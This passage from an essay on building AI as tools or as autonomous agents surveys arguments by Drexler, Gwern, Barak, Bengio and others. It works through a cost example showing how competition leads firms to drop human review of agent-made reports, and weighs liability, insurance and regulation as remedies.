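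Drexler accepts much of this, and expects competition to push people to hand decisions to AI in trading or missile defence. But Drexler argues that people have time to choose in strategic decisions, and an AI that can make these decisions excellently can also suggest excellent options. Drexler adds that finding out what people want is part of design work, so some human involvement there adds value instead of delaying it.

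The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of AI's value comes from fast decisions. Speed can be worth more to a firm than to society, since a trading firm that reacts a millisecond sooner may just take profits from a slower one.

In the Epoch AI essay discussed in the previous section, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil expect most of AI's value to come from automating labour across the economy. They attribute most productivity growth to causes other than scientific research, which weakens any case for assistive tools that relies mainly on faster science. But people can still check the work when a job is automated. Their view implies that a large share of AI's value depends on unsupervised operation only if checking takes up a substantial part of the time saved or limits output that people would buy.

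### The technical case against tools

Gwern also argues that systems able to act become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. An experiment that adapts to early results can be at least 50% more efficient than one that follows a fixed plan. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

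Most of these actions take place inside a computer or during training, long before a result reaches a customer. A firm can let an agent choose its own data and still have an accountant read the final report. The argument is therefore much stronger against systems that only predict than against supervised delegation. Bengio and colleagues dispute it even for systems that only predict, since they think a system can design good experiments from probabilities alone, without pursuing goals.

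Human approval slows learning when each lesson requires a separate action in the real world. A laboratory that could run 100 short trials a day will learn more slowly if its staff approve only ten. Approving a plan for all 100 at once would avoid most of the delay but would give staff less control over each trial.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a middle position. Barak thinks nearly all of the intelligence in a model such as GPT-3.5 came from predicting existing text, which used about 99.9% of the computing. A small amount of further training then turned the model into a chatbot or an agent. Barak concludes that intelligence and agency are separable, but doesn't claim that tools would bring the same economic benefits as agents, or that people must always stay in the loop. The 99.9% figure describes older models, and developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

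If Barak is right, turning a tool into an agent takes little effort. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AI to be more effective also tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. A rule requiring AI systems to be tools would therefore have to cover how firms use them as well as how developers build them.

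### Why a firm drops review when its rival does

Competition can lead firms to drop review even when it is worth its price. Suppose two firms sell financial reports prepared by agents. Each report costs $5 to produce and $86 to review. One report in a hundred contains a serious error, which costs $20,000 if it takes effect, and reviewers catch 80% of these errors. The firm that sold the report pays 10% of the loss, and lenders who relied on the report bear the rest.

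| Average per report | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Run and review | $91 | $5 |
| Error losses the firm pays | $4 | $20 |
| Firm's total cost | $95 | $25 |
| Error losses to others | $36 | $180 |

By dropping the review, a firm saves $70 per report and costs others an extra $144.

Now suppose buyers want 1,000 reports and can't tell which ones a person has checked. If both firms keep review, or both drop it, they split the market and each makes a profit of $10 per report. If only one drops review, it charges $90 and sells 900 reports, while its rival sells 100 at $105. The table shows one firm's profit.

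| | Rival reviews | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm reviews** | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| **Firm drops review** | $58,500 | $5,000 |

Each firm earns more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. But once both have dropped it, competition lowers the price to $35 and each earns $5,000, the same as before. Buyers save $70,000 in total and others lose an extra $144,000, so society is $74,000 worse off. A manager who refused to drop review would protect the lenders behind only 100 of the reports.

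Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure among AI developers and countries, where competition favours more autonomous systems. They see global coordination as the only solution. The Future of Life Institute argues that companies will abandon voluntary commitments if keeping them means losing to rivals, so it wants binding standards.

### What liability, insurance and a common rule would change

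Aguirre lists liability among the remedies in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*. In the example, review costs $86 per report and prevents an average of $160 in losses, so a firm keeps it if it has to pay more than about 54% of the losses (86 ÷ 160). With full liability, a report costs the firm $131 with review and $205 without it, so a firm that drops review can no longer undercut its rival.

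Liability fails if those harmed can't prove what went wrong. If only half of them are compensated, the firm pays 50% of the losses and still drops the review. Liability also fails if the firm can't pay. A firm with less than $10,750 to lose from an error has too little at stake to justify the review. If the same average loss came from one error in 10,000 that cost $2 million, that threshold would rise to more than $1 million.

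Compulsory insurance solves the problem of firms that can't pay damages, provided the premium depends on whether the firm reviews its reports. With full liability, a fair premium would be $40 per report with review and $200 without. The $160 difference is more than the cost of review, so a firm saves money by reviewing. If the insurer charges every firm the same premium, that incentive disappears. The insurer therefore has to find out whether reviewers read the work, and it can't learn this from approval logs.

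Insurers do have an advantage over a single firm, because they see more of the rare failures. If one task in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a firm that completes 3,000 tasks will probably never see a failure. An insurer that covers 100 such firms would see about 30 and could price the risk.

A rule that requires every firm to review its work removes the advantage of dropping review. Both firms in the example earn $5,000 with or without the rule, so they have little reason to oppose it. But the rule also covers work that doesn't need a check. If an error cost $1,000 instead of $20,000, review would cost $86 per report and prevent only $8 of losses.

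A limit on the error rate would be more flexible than a requirement for human review, because a firm could use the cheapest method of checking. The Future of Life Institute's numerical risk limits resemble such a rule. Compliance would be hard to prove, because establishing a very low error rate takes thousands of checks that find no errors.

National rules also don't bind foreign rivals. Tegmark expects countries to adopt standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and to harmonise them later. Bengio and colleagues think countries will find it easier to agree if safe AI can already supply many of the benefits.

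None of these remedies guarantees that a person stays involved where speed is decisive. The trading firm Knight Capital lost its own money when its software malfunctioned in 2012. Gwern argues that a high-frequency trading firm could not keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, even though losses mount when people are slow to intervene.

### Buyers who pay for reliability

The example assumes that strangers bear most of the losses. If buyers bear them, and know which firm reviews its work, competition favours the firm that does. A reviewed report then costs a buyer $105 plus $36 in expected losses, or $141. An unreviewed one costs at least $215, which is the lowest price of $35 plus $180 in expected losses. A hospital or a bank that buys AI work may therefore insist on human review even if no law requires it.

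Buyers can't tell from experience alone which firm is careful, because someone who buys one unreviewed report a month has an 89% chance of going a full year without a serious error. A firm can show that it is careful by offering to pay for any losses, since that promise costs it an average of $40 per report if it reviews its reports and $200 if it doesn't. Independent audits could also show which firms are careful.

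One reason for doubt, according to Drexler, is that competition often rewards what appeals to buyers over what is good for them, as with news that spreads widely whether or not it is true. An agent that writes confident, attractive reports might outsell a more accurate one.

Buyers who want reliability will want a person involved only as long as that person improves the result. Gwern describes how the human role shrank in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mostly chose among moves that the computers suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

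The same can happen in office work. If one result in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors makes things worse if they also spoil more than about 0.8% of the correct results. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, the limit falls to about 0.08%. Above that limit, the buyers who care most about reliability would pay to have the reviewer removed.
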